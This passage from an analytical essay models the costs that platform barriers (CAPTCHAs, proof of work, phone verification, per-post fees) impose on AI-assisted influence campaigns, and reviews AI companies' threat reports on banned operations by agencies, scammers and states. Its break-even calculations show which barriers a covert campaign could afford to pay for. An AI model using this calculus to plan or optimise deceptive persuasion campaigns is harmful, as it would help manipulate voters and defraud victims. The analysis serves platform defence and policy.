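- Proof of work takes 346 seconds per post on a processor core that costs two cents an hour. The campaign has no hijacked computers.

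| Barrier | Added cost | Total cost per post | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.037 cents | $4 |
| CAPTCHA at sign-up | $200 | 0.077 cents | $8 |
| CAPTCHA on every post | $500 | 0.137 cents | $14 |
| Proof of work on every post | $961 | 0.229 cents | $23 |
| Phone code at $0.10 | $1,000 | 0.237 cents | $24 |
| All four of the above together | $2,661 | 0.569 cents | $57 |
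| One-cent charge per post | $5,000 | 1.037 cents | $104 |
| Phone code at $0.10, removal after 10 posts | $1,000 | 1.037 cents | $104 |
| Phone code at $4.93 | $49,300 | 9.897 cents | $990 |

The campaign is worth running as long as a persuaded voter costs less than $100. It would still be worth running with both kinds of CAPTCHA, proof of work and the cheap phone code all in place at once, because it would spend $2,846 to gain $5,000. With all of these barriers, honest users would have to solve a puzzle and wait several minutes or more for every post.

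With ten-cent phone codes in place, removing accounts after ten posts instead of 50 raises the cost per post to 1.037 cents, the same as with a one-cent charge on its own. The 10,000 accounts then make only 100,000 posts, which cost $1,037 and persuade ten people, worth $1,000 to the operator. Making all 500,000 posts would take 50,000 accounts. Honest users pay nothing extra unless the platform removes some of them by mistake, whereas the one-cent charge applies to everybody. The Japanese phone code is the most effective barrier in these calculations, but it would stop the campaign only if the platform refused numbers from cheaper countries.

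These results depend heavily on the response rate.

| Exposures needed to persuade one voter | Break-even cost per post | Barriers that stop the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 14 cents | None |
| 2,000, Chen and colleagues' figure for advertisements | 5 cents | Phone code at $4.93 |
| 10,000 | 1 cent | Phone code at $4.93, one-cent charge, removal after 10 posts |
| 100,000 | 0.1 cents | All except the CAPTCHA at sign-up |
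| 1,000,000 | 0.01 cents | None needed, because the text costs more than the post is worth |

Changing the value of a voter has the same effect on the break-even cost as changing the response rate. If a sender could persuade voters through advertisements at $7 each, the break-even cost is 0.07 cents a post, and even a CAPTCHA at sign-up makes posting more expensive than advertising. That sender may then switch to advertising, where the platform at least knows who is paying. A sender who can't advertise and values a voter at $1,000 would still make a large profit under the one-cent charge.

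### The audiences real operations reached

The budget assumes one viewer per post. The best public evidence on what AI-assisted operations achieve comes from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. OpenAI and Anthropic rate many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six.

Influence operations have had widely varying results. An influence-for-hire group used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts, which reached tens of thousands of real ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Most of the content from nine later operations covered in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) drew little or no real engagement. The other main source is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

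| Operation | What it ran | Audience | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency working for hire | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts and 8,913 articles | Little engagement for most content | Two | Anthropic |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts for a local FM station | Daily radio broadcasts, with pick-up by local news outlets | Four | Anthropic |
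| Campaign for a Russian man accused of leading a cult in Argentina | Fake news pages and comments | A few hundred followers per page, with single-digit engagement on typical posts | Low Four, because some regional news sites carried its articles | OpenAI |
| Russian operation in several African countries | Facebook pages and long articles | About 3,000 followers on one page and almost none on three others | Low Four, because news sites carried its articles | OpenAI |
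| Content farm tied to Rybar, a Russian media network | Posts on X and Telegram | Tens of thousands of followers on many accounts | High Three | OpenAI |

The operations that reached a substantial audience mostly used channels that already had one, such as a radio station, a news site or an account with many followers. None of the barriers on new accounts would have affected the radio broadcasts. Fake accounts did much worse, and Chinese campaigns had a similar record. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one cluster of accounts that used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins on several platforms. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout for a Chinese campaign against American data centres, and it rated a related cluster Category One (it found the cluster's posts on only one platform).

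The record probably understates what operations can achieve. AI companies can see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and Anthropic stopped several before they had built an audience. Nobody has measured the operations that went undetected. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because people can read a post without responding to it.

### The post that escapes

Platforms' recommendation systems show popular posts to strangers as well as followers, free of charge, so one successful post could pay for thousands of failures. At one cent per exposure, a post with 150,000 viewers is worth $1,500 to the sender.

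Suppose a share h of posts each reach H people and every other post reaches one. The average audience is then roughly

n = 1 + h × H

If H is 150,000 and one post in 100,000 succeeds, the average audience rises to 2.5 and the break-even cost to 2.5 cents, so the one-cent charge no longer stops the campaign. If one post in 10,000 succeeds, the break-even cost is 16 cents, and the campaign can afford every barrier in the budget, including the Japanese phone code.

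The figure of 150,000 views comes from a real case. An operator of the Rybar content farm generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference better than the use of AI did. If so, a new account could not have counted on the same audience. Somebody had spent time or money building the larger account's following, so a platform that removed it would destroy something worth far more than a ten-cent phone code.

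Six posts are too few to show how often an unknown account succeeds, and the other evidence isn't much stronger. Even if none of the French agency's 8,913 articles had found a large audience, a campaign with a one-in-10,000 chance per article would also fail every time in 41% of cases. The evidence therefore can't rule out a success rate high enough to overcome every barrier in the budget.

Two things limit how far a business can rely on free reach. People have only so much time to read, so if AI multiplies the number of posts tenfold, the average post gets roughly a tenth of the viewers. A post with 150,000 viewers also attracts more scrutiny from moderators, journalists and rival users than one with 57, though they may not find it until most of those viewers have seen it and it has served the sender's purpose.

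### Four kinds of sender

Scammers can often afford the most per message, because a victim is worth far more than a vote. One romance scam run from Cambodia asked a single victim for 20.5 million Indonesian rupiah, about $1,200. At $1,000 per victim, a scammer breaks even on a one-cent message if one recipient in 100,000 pays. According to OpenAI, the operation was already buying advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. The scammers used invented names, so if exposed they lost little more than the time it took to invent new ones. But they have to collect money through banks or payment services, as pill sellers did, which leaves them vulnerable to barriers unrelated to sending.

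Clients often pay consultants whether or not anyone changes their mind. The French agency wrote for different political sides depending on the client, and its thousands of unread articles may still have looked like good value to whoever paid for them. The user behind the Rybar content farm drafted proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The 10,000-account campaign with ten-cent phone codes costs $1,185 including text, or 0.2% of that budget. A barrier that doubled the campaign's cost would hardly change the proposal. A firm with a known address has reason to fear exposure, since clients can leave and regulators can fine it, as they fined the American who commissioned the fake Biden call.

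Domestic campaigns can advertise and text people under their own names, and they already pay a penny a text. Conversations have been found to move existing supporters to act, which helps these campaigns most because many of their texts ask for donations. Secrecy is risky for them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a short warning that a chatbot was biased against a person's party made it 28% less persuasive. If exposure had the same effect on a campaign's posts, the break-even cost would fall from one cent to 0.72 cents, before counting any votes lost to the scandal. Even though Velez and colleagues' assistant was restrained, users rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Some domestic operators take the risk anyway. Anthropic banned a pro-government operator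 who was preparing fake grassroots posts for Kenya's 2027 election.

States can afford every barrier in the budget. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. If 300 staff cost $5,000 a year each, the payroll is $1.5 million, about 30 times the price of 10,000 Japanese phone codes. Being publicly identified deters a government less than a firm, because a government can deny involvement and foreign courts can rarely reach its employees. Much of this work had aims other than persuading voters. The reports also described filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts, forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate critics. The value of silencing one critic doesn't depend on how many people see a post, so a break-even cost per exposure doesn't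 show when that sender would stop.
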